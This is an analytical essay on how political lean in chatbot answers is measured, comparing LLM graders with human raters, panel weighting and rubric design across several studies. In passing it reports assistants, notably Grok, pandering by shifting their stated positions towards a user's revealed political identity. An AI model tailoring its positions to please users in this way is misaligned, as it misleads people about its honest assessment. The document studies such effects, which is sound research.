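The graders put the three answers in the right order and far apart, but placed the balanced one about 15.5 points to the left of zero. This affects the study's conclusions about how far each model leans. Seven of the eight models it tested averaged between −24.8 and −38.6. Measured from the balanced answer instead of from zero, they would still lean left, but by 9.3 to 23.1 points. Grok averaged +7.8, which the study could not distinguish from zero. Measured from the balanced answer, it would be at +23.3, more than three standard errors to the right.

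The balanced answer may not be the better zero point, since there was only one and it may have leaned left itself. The scoring formula may also have pushed its score left. The graders rated each answer on ten traits, five that the study treats as liberal and five as conservative, and the formula combined the ratings. If the trait "nuanced pragmatism" counts as liberal, as its contrast with "moral certainty" suggests, a balanced answer will score left of zero partly because it is balanced.

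A fixed offset of 15.5 points would not affect a measured shift, but stretching one side of the scale more than the other would. The graders scored the balanced answer 34.6 points from the left-leaning one and 77.8 from the right-leaning one. If the two partisan answers were equally far from balance, the graders stretched the right half of the scale to more than twice the length of the left half. But the right-leaning answer may have been more extreme, and three controls aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

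Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (*Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave 26 models the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles and asked them to score each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They report that the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The average error relative to the reference labels was −0.26, and 24 of the 26 models erred to the left on average. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 had the largest average error, −1.06.

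The −0.26 is the average error over all the articles, not only the neutral ones, and each article's reference label is its outlet's rating. A plain report of a court ruling is labelled right-wing if it comes from a right-wing outlet, so a model that correctly scores it as neutral will seem to have erred to the left. The reverse happens with left-wing outlets, and the two effects nearly cancel here. Based on the published counts, a model that scored every article as zero would have had an average error of about −0.09. Placing articles too close to the middle therefore explains at most about a third of the −0.26, unless right-wing outlets publish a larger share of neutral-sounding articles. The rest could come from the models or the outlet ratings putting the neutral point in the wrong place.

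Sakhawat and colleagues also found that the models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.1% of far-right ones. That comparison is fragile because the far-left figure comes from 78 labels, or just three articles labeled by 26 models each.

### One audit with two graders

The best evidence on how much the choice of grader matters comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026), which tested six AI assistants in conversations with scripted users. Each user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded all 27,828 answers, one at a time and without seeing the conversation. They first labelled each answer as taking a position, refusing, or stating one side as simply correct, then scored the positions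 of the non-refusals from 0 to 10.

Overall, the graders gave the same label to 93.9% of answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Agreement varied widely between topics.

| Topic | Same label | Cohen's kappa for labels | Correlation of scores | Average gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 95.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Catalan independence | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Climate change | 88.6% | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
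| Nazism | 98.0% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Pineapple on pizza | 93.9% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Gun control | 96.2% | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.44 |

The kappa for Nazism is low mainly because nearly every answer took a position. On climate change, the graders often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus counted as taking a position or reporting a fact. The low correlation on gun control reflects a real problem with the scores.

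In Timoneda's audit, some assistants answered only "Yes" or "No" when users demanded a straight answer on whether people should have free access to guns. On a scale from 0 for unrestricted access to 10 for a near-total ban, GPT-5.5 scored every bare "Yes" as 0 and almost every bare "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. The audit tested whether a user's views on abortion affected an assistant's answers about guns, and the result for xAI's Grok depended on this difference between graders. The effect was 0.43 points per step on a five-step scale of user identity with GPT-5.5 as the grader, but 0.11 with Claude, too small to distinguish from zero. Counting the words gives clearer evidence than either grader's scores. Grok answered "Yes" in 35% of its gun-control answers to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who supported abortion rights.

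The choice of grader reversed one result about Nazism. Timoneda compared the answers given to a Nazi sympathiser with those given to a neutral user. Grok seemed to condemn Nazism more strongly to the sympathiser under one grader, and less strongly under the other. The final prompt demanded a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, and most answers were just "Yes". In context, that is the strongest possible condemnation, a 10, but in many cases one grader scored it 5 and the other 0. When Timoneda rescored the short answers in context, 75 of Grok's scores changed and the difference between the two users disappeared.

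A retrained model that gives shorter answers could produce a false shift in the same way. Graders need to see the question, or at least enough of it to interpret a one-word reply.

Whether a grader labels an answer as a refusal can matter as much as the score it gives. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion, using GPT-5.5 as the only grader. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, and with refusals counted as 5, the average moved 0.4 points to the right, from 5.10 to 4.72. Among answers that took a position, those given to strongly liberal users moved almost 5 points to the right, from 9.2 to 4.4, while those given to moderately conservative users moved 1.7 points to the left. Each of these group averages comes from only 20 to 50 answers, but the change for liberal users is too large to dismiss. A grader that labelled the same answers as refusals would not have detected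 this change.

Both graders were also among the six systems under test, but their scores don't look like favouritism towards their own developers. On abortion, GPT-5.5 found more pandering in OpenAI's assistant than Claude did. By GPT-5.5's scores, the assistant moved 0.90 points towards the user for each step of identity, compared with 0.67 by Claude's. On Catalan independence, GPT-5.5 found less pandering in OpenAI's assistant than Claude did (1.10 against 1.23), but the gap was wider for Mistral's assistant (1.14 against 1.35). Timoneda recalculated every result with each grader alone. The results that the audit relies on kept their direction and significance, apart from three small ones, including Grok's gun-control effect. Any study that uses tested models as graders should include this check, which takes little work.

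### What a panel of graders can fix

Several graders should be better than one, but only for some kinds of error. Suppose each grader's score is the answer's true position plus an error s that all the graders share and an error u of its own. The average of k graders is then

panel score = true position + s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)/k

If the graders' individual errors are independent, the average of those errors tends to shrink as the panel grows. If each grader's individual error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation of the average is about 3.5 points for three graders and 2 for nine. Adding graders does not reduce the error they all share.

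PoliticsBench's panel may have had this problem. PoliticsBench used three graders chosen to span the political spectrum. In early experiments, Grok was the rightmost, GPT-4.1-mini the leftmost and Claude near the middle. Yet their scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 around a mean of −15.5. If that answer was balanced, averaging the scores did almost nothing to correct the error.

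Choosing graders by their own political lean assumes that lean predicts grading errors. Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.065) between models' economic positions on a political quiz and their errors in labelling economic news. GPT-4.1-mini, the leftmost grader in PoliticsBench, had the smallest average error of all 26 models in the news test, at 0.004. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that PoliticsBench chose its graders badly, but it makes more sense to choose graders by their errors on anchor responses than by their politics. A near-zero average error isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4.1-mini was often wrong in both directions, and its errors on single articles had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

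Combining graders' verdicts can introduce new errors. When GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" on guns as 0 and Claude scored it as 5, the average was 2.5, a score neither had given. Timoneda's main analysis also excluded any answer that the two graders labelled differently. On the harmless question of pineapple on pizza, this rule gave DeepSeek's assistant a refusal rate of 90% when the user had revealed nothing, compared with 18% under GPT-5.5 alone. The graders had disagreed about light-hearted replies that avoided the question, so excluding those replies left mostly refusals. A study that uses a panel of graders should therefore report how many answers it excluded and whether that number changed after retraining.

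Fixing the rubric sometimes helps more than adding another grader. In a pilot for a separate analysis, Timoneda instructed graders to count pushback against the user as a lean away from the user's side, although the scale measured support for legal abortion. When a reply argued for exceptions to a user who wanted none, one grader gave it a 6 and the other a 3. Across the pilot, their scores correlated at −0.17. Timoneda rewrote that rubric rule so that graders scored the position the reply ended on, and the correlation in a new sample of 30 replies was 0.73. The samples were small, but an average of the original scores would have had no clear meaning.

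A panel can avoid self-grading by leaving out the grader whose developer made the model under test. This works when a developer measures one model before and after a change, because the same graders score both versions. It works less well for rankings, since different panels would grade Claude and GPT models, and a difference between the panels could look like a difference between the models. Publishing each grader's results separately avoids that problem and shows whether a shift depends on one grader. To detect errors that all the graders share, a developer needs anchor responses that people from both political sides have already rated for lean.

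## How people score political lean

To rate an answer for lean, a person reads it, usually with the question that prompted it, and says which side it favours, if any. The researcher turns these replies into numbers and combines them. The result depends on who the raters are, what they see, how the researcher words the rating question, and how the researcher combines the replies.

The wording of the question determines whether people rate an answer's stance ("Does this answer support a higher minimum wage?") or its slant ("Is this answer slanted, and towards which side?").

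The choice of scale also affects the scores. Three options (left, neither, right) are easy to use, but they give a slight lean and a strong one the same score. Longer scales record how strong the lean is. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used seven points, from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side, though with two AI judges instead of people. On a long scale, however, one person's 2 may be another's 3. Showing raters two answers side by side makes differences easier to notice, but a mildly left-wing answer may look neutral beside a strongly left-wing one.

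### Experts, crowd workers and ordinary users

Experts, such as the trained coders who classify party manifestos for political scientists, know the issues and can apply a detailed rubric. They can recognise one party's favourite argument in an answer where a casual reader would miss it. But they are expensive, so studies tend to use only a few, and their personal views may not average out.

Crowd workers are cheaper, and a researcher can recruit hundreds of them. But they need simpler instructions, and the people who do paid tasks online are not representative of the country. Some also answer carelessly, so researchers usually include a few questions with obvious answers to identify these workers.

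Ordinary users' perceptions of slant are the ones a developer most needs to know, but their usual feedback is too vague. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall made this point in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. A developer can't tell from a "like" on a chatbot's answer whether the user was reacting to its slant or to something else. Votes for the better answer on sites such as Arena and Compar:IA have the same limitation. A survey can solve this by asking a representative sample directly about slant, but it costs much more.

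### Ten thousand Americans and 24 models

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall published the largest survey of this kind in May 2025. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship. They wanted questions that people might ask a chatbot, so they also asked respondents for suggestions and added some of them, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

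In all, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, an average of 18 each. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* describes how they compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Grimmer told Fox Business that respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers used these replies to calculate how often people considered a model's answers biased, and in which direction.

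Averaging the respondents' judgements gives a slant score, with negative numbers for the Democratic side. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents perceived a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents perceived a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

An average score like −0.17 can describe very different reactions to an answer. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a left slant, +1 for a right slant and 0 for none. The average would be −0.17 if 17 people in 100 saw a left slant and 83 saw none, but also if 50 saw a left slant, 33 a right slant and 17 none. Most people accept the first answer, while most object to the second. The share of people who see any slant distinguishes the two, since it is 17% for the first and 83% for the second.

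The number of judgements also makes the scores look more certain than they are. One respondent's 18 judgements are not independent, because a person who thinks all chatbots are left-wing will probably bring that belief to every comparison. There were also only 30 questions, so recruiting more people would show more precisely how Americans perceive these answers but reveal nothing about the same models' answers on other subjects.

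Republicans and Democrats agreed more on the direction of the slant than on its size. On 18 of the 30 questions, both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven companies' models, but Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times Google's. Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants the parties saw were probably slight.

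Answers about whether the United States should keep the death penalty show what respondents in *AI's Political Architecture* were reacting to. Respondents saw an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It supported abolition because an execution gives nobody a second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that the death penalty deters crime. They saw a Google model's answer as neutral. It included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. They saw an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

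The researchers repeated the survey in late summer 2025 with newer models. This time people perceived the strongest left slant in xAI's Grok, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one. Grok may not have moved left relative to OpenAI's models, because the raters could have changed instead. President Trump signed the order on neutral AI in July, between the two surveys, and a public argument about "woke AI" could change what people notice in a chatbot's answers. Surveys that will be compared across dates should therefore reuse some of the old answers, since a change in how people rate the same answers would show that the raters have changed.

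All these models are out of date, but some evidence suggests the pattern has lasted. In the *Washington Post* test of June 2026, ChatGPT leaned left and Gemini gave both sides. The test drew on the same team's questions, according to Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The *Post* recorded which arguments appeared, not what readers perceived, so its test can't show whether Americans still see the same slant.

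### A neutrality instruction, judged by people

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people judge the answers. This measures a shift, since the instruction was the only deliberate change. Respondents perceived significantly less left-wing slant in the instructed answers, so the shift was positive (to the right). It also brought the models closer to neutral, because they had started on the left. The effect was strongest among Republicans.

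The instructed answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Harrison reports that users thought these answers were higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. Users may have been responding to fairer content, a more careful tone, or both. This distinction matters less for slant than for stance, because slant is whatever readers perceive. But the result doesn't show that the models would write equally good essays for opposing sides, or that they would choose differently if forced to pick a policy.

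The stronger effect among Republicans isn't surprising, because they perceived more slant to begin with, so their ratings had further to move before reaching zero. The size of the overall shift therefore depends on how many Republicans are in the sample.

In the late-summer survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. That finding alone is weak evidence that people want neutrality, because a reader who dislikes an answer may call it both slanted and poor. The neutrality instruction provides stronger evidence, because the researchers used it to change the answers themselves and the quality ratings rose.

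Hall warned that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Hall also suspects that an "I'll just tell you facts" tone could come across as biased, and the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. The researchers don't think this problem explains their results, since their questions were mostly about values and both parties saw slant. That seems right for a question like the death penalty, but it doesn't justify applying the method to questions of fact. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Few people would consider that answer an improvement, even if it has little partisan slant.

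### Why two people score the same answer differently

The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans on both sides to think the same coverage is biased against them. The best-known demonstration is *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), which studied reactions to news coverage of a 1982 massacre in Beirut. Lebanese Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the area, and the coverage dealt largely with how responsible Israel was. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news and then gave them a questionnaire.

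| Average response | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour), with 5 as fair | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

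Vallone and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that partisans hold the coverage to different standards. A viewer who believes nearly all the evidence supports one side will think a report that gives both sides equal weight is unfair. The other is that partisans notice or remember different things, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest. The groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers statistically controlled for what students thought the programmes contained, so both causes seem to contribute.

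In both partisan groups, students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. Recruiting experts may therefore not avoid partisan disagreement. The evidence is limited, though, because the students rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know more also tended to care more. Among neutral students, the better informed gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

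The effect doesn't always appear. Vallone and colleagues first looked for it in coverage of the 1980 presidential election. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the vote, 66% called the media fair, though 89% of those who saw a bias thought it hurt their own candidate. Experiments after the election found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few participants still had strong feelings about the candidates. Raters of language models will probably also disagree more on some topics than on others. At a 2025 Hoover Institution conference, Westwood called political neutrality "a moving target" and presented evidence that the slant people perceive depends on both their ideology and the topic.

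The hostile media effect can explain why Republicans in the chatbot surveys saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did. But if it were the whole explanation, Democrats would have seen a right-wing slant, and they mostly saw a left-wing one too. Perhaps they recognised an argument for abolishing the death penalty, for example, as one from their own side without thinking it unfair. Their agreement with Republicans about the direction is the best evidence that the slant isn't just imagined by people who object to it.

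Being told who wrote a text can also change how people rate it. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos. They assigned party labels at random and left some statements unlabelled, so any consistent difference between labels had to come from the labels themselves. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as pro-immigration if it was labelled as the Greens', but labels for mainstream parties had no effect.

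Coders were *less* likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it was labeled as coming from a populist radical right party, the opposite of what we would expect if they had relied on the party's reputation. This may be a contrast effect, since a moderately strict statement can seem mild for a radical party. Coders also seem to have relied on labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Many chatbot answers are ambiguous, so raters shouldn't know which company's model wrote an answer or whether it came from before or after retraining.

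Some raters may answer to send a partisan message rather than to report what they perceive. Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, objects that crowd surveys can't prevent these "expressive" answers. Vallone and colleagues made a similar point about complaints to broadcasters, which can be a way to press for more favorable coverage. For example, a Republican who wants AI companies to change their models might call every answer left-wing, regardless of its content.

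Chen does not show that respondents in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey did this, and some details of the survey count against it as a full explanation. Respondents didn't know which company's model had written an answer, so they couldn't target a company they disliked, and Democrats had no obvious partisan motive to report a left-wing slant. Expressive responding could still have exaggerated the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings. A researcher could check by including a few model answers that openly argue for a conservative policy, since anyone who rates those as left-wing is either careless or insincere.

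Chen's solution is to replace the raters with software classifiers. This removes expressive answers, but the classifier for political lean also needs validating, and Chen tested it on only twelve paragraphs, each written to typify one ideology. Success on such clear cases is weak evidence that it can handle subtle ones.

### How the party mix moves the average

If groups of raters rate differently, the average depends on how many people from each group take part. In the invented example below, two panels of 100 people rate a model's answers from −10 to +10 before and after retraining. Each party's average ratings are the same in both panels.

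| | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Independents | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Republicans | −5.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 |
| Panel A (50 Democrats, 30 independents, 20 Republicans) | −2.1 | −0.95 | +1.15 |
| Panel B (20 Democrats, 30 independents, 50 Republicans) | −3.3 | −1.4 | +1.9 |

The panels disagree about how far the answers lean, as expected, but they also disagree about how much retraining shifted that lean. If Republicans had rated every answer 4 points further left than Democrats did, the gap would have cancelled out when the shift was calculated. It doesn't cancel because retraining changed Republicans' ratings more than Democrats'.

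Changing panels between the two measurements is worse. If Panel A scores the model before retraining and Panel B scores it after, the measured shift is only +0.7, while the opposite order gives +2.35. Without retraining the model, a developer could replace Panel A with Panel B and measure a shift of 1.2 points to the left.

Weighting corrects for a panel's party mix. The researcher decides what share w each group g should have and combines the groups' means m:

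weighted mean = Σ w_g × m_g

If the target is 30% Democrats, 40% independents and 30% Republicans, both panels give −2.6 before and −1.15 after, a shift of +1.45. In Panel A, each Republican's rating then counts 2.5 times as much as each Democrat's, which makes the result less precise. If ratings vary equally within each group, the weighted mean from Panel A's 100 people is about as reliable as an unweighted mean from 86 people.

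Weighting by party can't correct for differences within a party. If the Republicans who join online panels are unusually suspicious of technology companies, giving them more weight makes the problem worse. The researcher also has to choose which population the weights should match. The adult population, voters and the chatbot's users are all reasonable choices, and the choice could affect whether a model is judged neutral. Another option is to give the two main parties equal weight, regardless of their size.

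Reporting each group separately avoids the choice. In the example, it shows that most of the change was in Republicans' perceptions, which can't be seen in either panel's average. The drawback is that each group's sample is smaller. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points, the mean for Panel A's 20 Republicans has a standard error of about 0.9. Stray's proposal of maximum equal approval also requires separate results, because an overall average can't show whether both sides approve equally.

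The 1985 experiment illustrates the danger. The 144 students rated the news coverage 3.9 on average, which suggests a bias against Israel. If the sizes of the two partisan groups had been swapped, to 68 pro-Arab and 27 pro-Israeli students, and each group's ratings had stayed the same, the average would have been 5.0. That is "fair and impartial" on the researchers' scale, even though neither partisan group thought the coverage was fair.

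### Is disagreement an error?

Researchers who label text have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as a fault, as Artstein and Poesio's survey does. Chen describes people's political beliefs as distorting their perception of bias. On this view, a good study reduces disagreement with better instructions and averages out the rest.

Hall takes the opposite view in *AI's Political Architecture*, arguing that bias depends on who perceives it. On this view, if a Republican and a Democrat perceive an answer differently, both are reporting accurately, and the difference is part of what the survey is meant to measure.

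Which view is right depends on the property being rated. Most disagreement about stance is error. For example, someone who reads "the minimum wage should rise" as opposition to a rise has misread it. Hall's view is more convincing for slant, but some differences between ratings are still meaningless, because some people click at random and a sincere rater may rate the same answer −2 on Monday and +1 on Friday.

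Researchers can estimate the noise in individual ratings by having people rate some answers twice. Suppose different people's ratings of one answer have a variance of 9, and the difference between the same person's two ratings has a variance of 4. Each rating contributes half of that 4, so the noise has a variance of 2. The remaining 7 of the original 9 comes from lasting differences between people.

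Lasting differences between raters can still include mistakes. The pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, and the pro-Israeli students thought 16% were. They had watched the same programmes, so at least one group's figure was badly off, and a careful count could help show which. The students also disagreed about how favourable the coverage *should* have been, which a count could not settle. Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness and declined to say which side was right. Raters of a chatbot's answers could mark the sentences they think are slanted and list any arguments they think are missing. If a rater complains that an answer left out the case against rent control, but the third paragraph contains it, the researcher can treat the complaint as an error. If the rater has read that paragraph and still thinks the answer favours tenants,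 the rating should stand.

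## Why LLM graders and people disagree

LLM graders and people sometimes agree closely. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o and three trained research assistants scored segments of television news for partisanship, and GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with the assistants' average. Other studies found much weaker agreement, but disagreement between a grader and a human panel doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong.

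Suppose an LLM grader scores an answer about the minimum wage at −1, while human raters give it an average of −4. The table lists five possible causes of the gap and a test for each.

| Cause | How it could arise here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | The grader looks for listed faults, while people say which side the answer favours | Give both the same question and the same material |
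| Different features | Loaded words affect the grader, while the choice of arguments affects people | Change one feature at a time and have both score each version |
| Different zero or scale | The grader's "neutral" is the panel's "slightly left" | Have both score the same anchor responses, and compare the scores themselves |
| Different identities | Most of the panel belongs to one party | Compare the grader with each group of raters separately |
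| Ambiguous text or rubric | Nobody can tell whether tentative support counts as support | Check whether the same answers divide people, then clarify the rubric and score again |

Several causes can operate at once. A developer who changes the rubric, the panel and the answers together won't learn which of them mattered.

### Different questions

Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, and the model writes a good one. A grader using OpenAI's rubric would be right not to penalise it, because the rubric counts one-sided coverage as a fault only when the user has not asked for it. A survey respondent who is asked which side the essay favours would also be right to say the left.

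*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises AI companies' benchmarks for not testing human evaluations and for loosely defining terms such as "balance" and "bias". Even surveys of people can give different results depending on whether they measure approval or slant, because a Democrat may say that an answer favours Democrats and still approve of it.

A developer can measure how much the question matters by giving both questions to both people and the grader. Suppose people score the answer −4 when asked about slant and −1.5 when applying the grader's rubric, while the grader scores it −3.5 when asked about slant and −1 with its rubric. The original gap, between the people's −4 and the grader's −1, was 3 points. The different questions account for 2.5 of those points. Only 0.5 comes from a difference between the grader and the people, so replacing the grader would hardly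 have reduced the gap.

### Different features: softer words and deeper reframing

A grader may also react to features that people barely notice. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found something close to this in *Can AI Debias the News?*, which compared real readers with readers simulated by language models. They started with 20 opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the liberal American outlet MSNBC, and kept the ten that a separate sample of 121 conservatives trusted least.

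In Study 1, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in ten headlines with milder synonyms, without changing the argument. In one headline about a Trump policy, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism", and a "license to discriminate" became a "permission to discriminate". Feroz and Kunst recruited 179 Republicans and excluded three who failed comprehension checks, leaving 176. Each person read all ten headlines, some in the original version and some in the softened one, chosen at random. The researchers then had o3-mini complete the same survey 176 times, each time with a prompt that gave the age, gender, race, trust in the media and other traits of one of the participants.

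In Study 2, o3-mini rewrote the same headlines more heavily, in a calmer style meant to suit conservatives. The policy was now "viewed as permitting discrimination", which presented the accusation as the opinion of unnamed people. The readers were 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats.

The table shows how much the rewriting changed Republicans' average ratings. Perceived bias is rated from 0 to 6, and everything else from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

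| Rating | Study 1: people | Study 1: simulated by o3-mini | Study 2: people | Study 2: simulated by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44* | −0.38* | −0.96* |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27* | +0.41* | +0.50* |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25* | +0.19* | +0.48* |
| Open to considering its perspective | +0.04 | +0.29* | +0.32* | +0.53* |

Softer words had no detectable effect on real Republicans but a clear effect on every rating by simulated ones. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, and all five produced the same pattern. Perceived bias fell by 0.24 to 0.44 points across the six models.

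Softer wording may have reduced perceived bias slightly in Study 1, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.22 to +0.04. A separate sample of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and, on a scale from 0 to 100, rated the originals 63.1 for bias and the softened versions 59.4. That difference is equivalent to about 0.22 points on the 0 to 6 scale, half of what o3-mini's simulation predicted. People apparently can notice the softer wording when they compare the two versions, but readers normally see only one. Similarly, a panel that compares a chatbot's old and new answers side by side may detect a shift that ordinary users would miss.

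Deeper reframing did affect people, and the simulations got the direction right but overstated some of the effects. With both parties combined, o3-mini's simulated readers reacted significantly more strongly than people on perceived bias and on whether the headline told the whole story, but not on trust or openness. Three of the six models (o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) also predicted a backlash among Democrats. No backlash occurred, and Democrats trusted the reframed headlines slightly more (0.14 points) than the originals.

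The simulations also mispredicted which readers the headlines would affect most. All six models predicted larger effects on some ratings among people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, the strength of that identification made no difference, and the headlines had the most effect on those who distrusted the media. GPT-5, the newest of the six models, made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings. All six models are now old, and all came from OpenAI.

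The experiments used only ten headlines from one outlet, and the rewriting sometimes changed more than the tone. Conservative raters judged that a factual claim had changed in 24% of their comparisons for Study 1 and 38% for Study 2. The main results held when Feroz and Kunst controlled for raters' judgments of how similar the two versions were in meaning, but Study 2 still can't completely separate a change in framing from a change in content.

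Simulating a reader is also a different task from applying a rubric. The simulated Republicans were predicting how a person would react. A grader whose rubric penalises loaded words is correct to record an improvement when those words disappear, even if no reader notices. So Feroz and Kunst's results don't show that graders apply rubrics badly, but they do show that a developer shouldn't assume people will perceive less slant because a grader found fewer loaded words. Nor should the developer rely on a model simulating a reader to check whether people perceive less slant. A direct test would have a rubric-based grader score the same pairs of headlines and compare its score changes with people's.

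### Do models follow words while people follow framing?

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) argues that models detect bias mainly from loaded words, while people consider framing and who is speaking. The study used about 15,000 news headlines and Facebook posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Three researchers labelled each text as biased against Israel, biased against Palestine, unbiased, or one of four other options. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, then settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5 matched the final labels on 55% of 2,961 texts, with a kappa of 0.34.

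The gap between 0.34 and 0.65 is large, but the explanation for it is less certain. The clearest examples of errors caused by single words come from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model. It labelled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, and it often treated a quotation in a headline as the writer's own opinion. GPT-5 instead tended to call a text unbiased when the case was subtle. The human raters also took loaded words into account. Their guidelines gave a headline about a "Hamas Terrorist Attack" as an example of bias against Palestine, because it used "terrorist" without context.

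Different instructions may also explain part of the gap. The researchers worked from detailed definitions and met every week to discuss difficult texts, while GPT-5's kappa of 0.34 came from a prompt without those definitions. When Banik and colleagues added definitions in a smaller test, agreement didn't improve. But most texts in that test were unbiased or unclear, and kappa was below 0.1 with or without the definitions, so the test is weak evidence about whether better instructions would help.

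### A different zero or a different scale

A grader and a panel can put every answer in the same order but disagree about every score. Suppose a grader gives three answers scores of −6, 0 and +6, and the panel's averages for them are −4, −1 and +2. The correlation is exactly 1. The relationship between the scores is

panel's score = a + b × grader's score

with a = −1 and b = 0.5. The value of a shows that an answer the grader considers neutral looks slightly left-wing to the panel. The value of b shows that the panel uses half as much of the scale, so a shift of 2 points by the grader's scores is a shift of 1 point by the panel's.

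The three graders in *PoliticsBench* scored a balanced control answer well to the left of zero. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people's bias scores rose with an LLM grader's scores but covered a narrower range. The people also struggled to score single answers consistently.

Averaging raters who disagree pulls a panel's scores towards the middle, so the scores can have a narrower range even if individual raters are willing to give extreme ones. If half a panel scores an answer at −6 and the other half at +2, the average is −2, even though nobody thought the answer was mildly left-wing. A researcher should therefore look at how widely individual ratings vary before concluding that people avoid extreme scores.

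Researchers can estimate a and b from anchor responses. The grader and the panel should score several anchor responses on each side and some balanced ones, because b may differ between the left and the right. The grader should also score each anchor response several times. Otherwise, random errors in its scores would flatten the fitted line and make b look too small.

### The human check in the study of identity and opinion

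Fu and colleagues checked their panel of three LLM graders against people on 100 answers, all from the condition in which users revealed both an identity and an opinion. They chose this condition because the graders agreed least there, which makes it a demanding test.

Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, who had not worked on the study, scored each answer from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) after seeing three sample answers for calibration. The correlation between the volunteers' average scores and the graders' average scores was 0.626. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.73.

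This is moderate evidence about levels. The further right the graders placed an answer, the further right the volunteers tended to place it. Some of the mismatch is probably noise. For example, if the graders' and volunteers' averages each had a reliability of 0.8, their correlation would be only 0.8 even if random error were the only source of disagreement.

The correlation could also make the graders look more precise than they are. The users in this condition expressed both left-wing and right-wing opinions, so many answers probably leaned clearly one way or the other. Suppose half the answers have a true position of −5 and half +5, and each scorer adds independent noise with a variance of 15. The true positions have a variance of 25, so the correlation is

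r = 25 / (25 + 15) = 0.625

That is almost exactly the correlation the researchers found. But in this example the scorers agree only about which side an answer is on, and their scores for the left-leaning answers are uncorrelated. Fu and colleagues could check for this by calculating the correlation separately for answers on each side.

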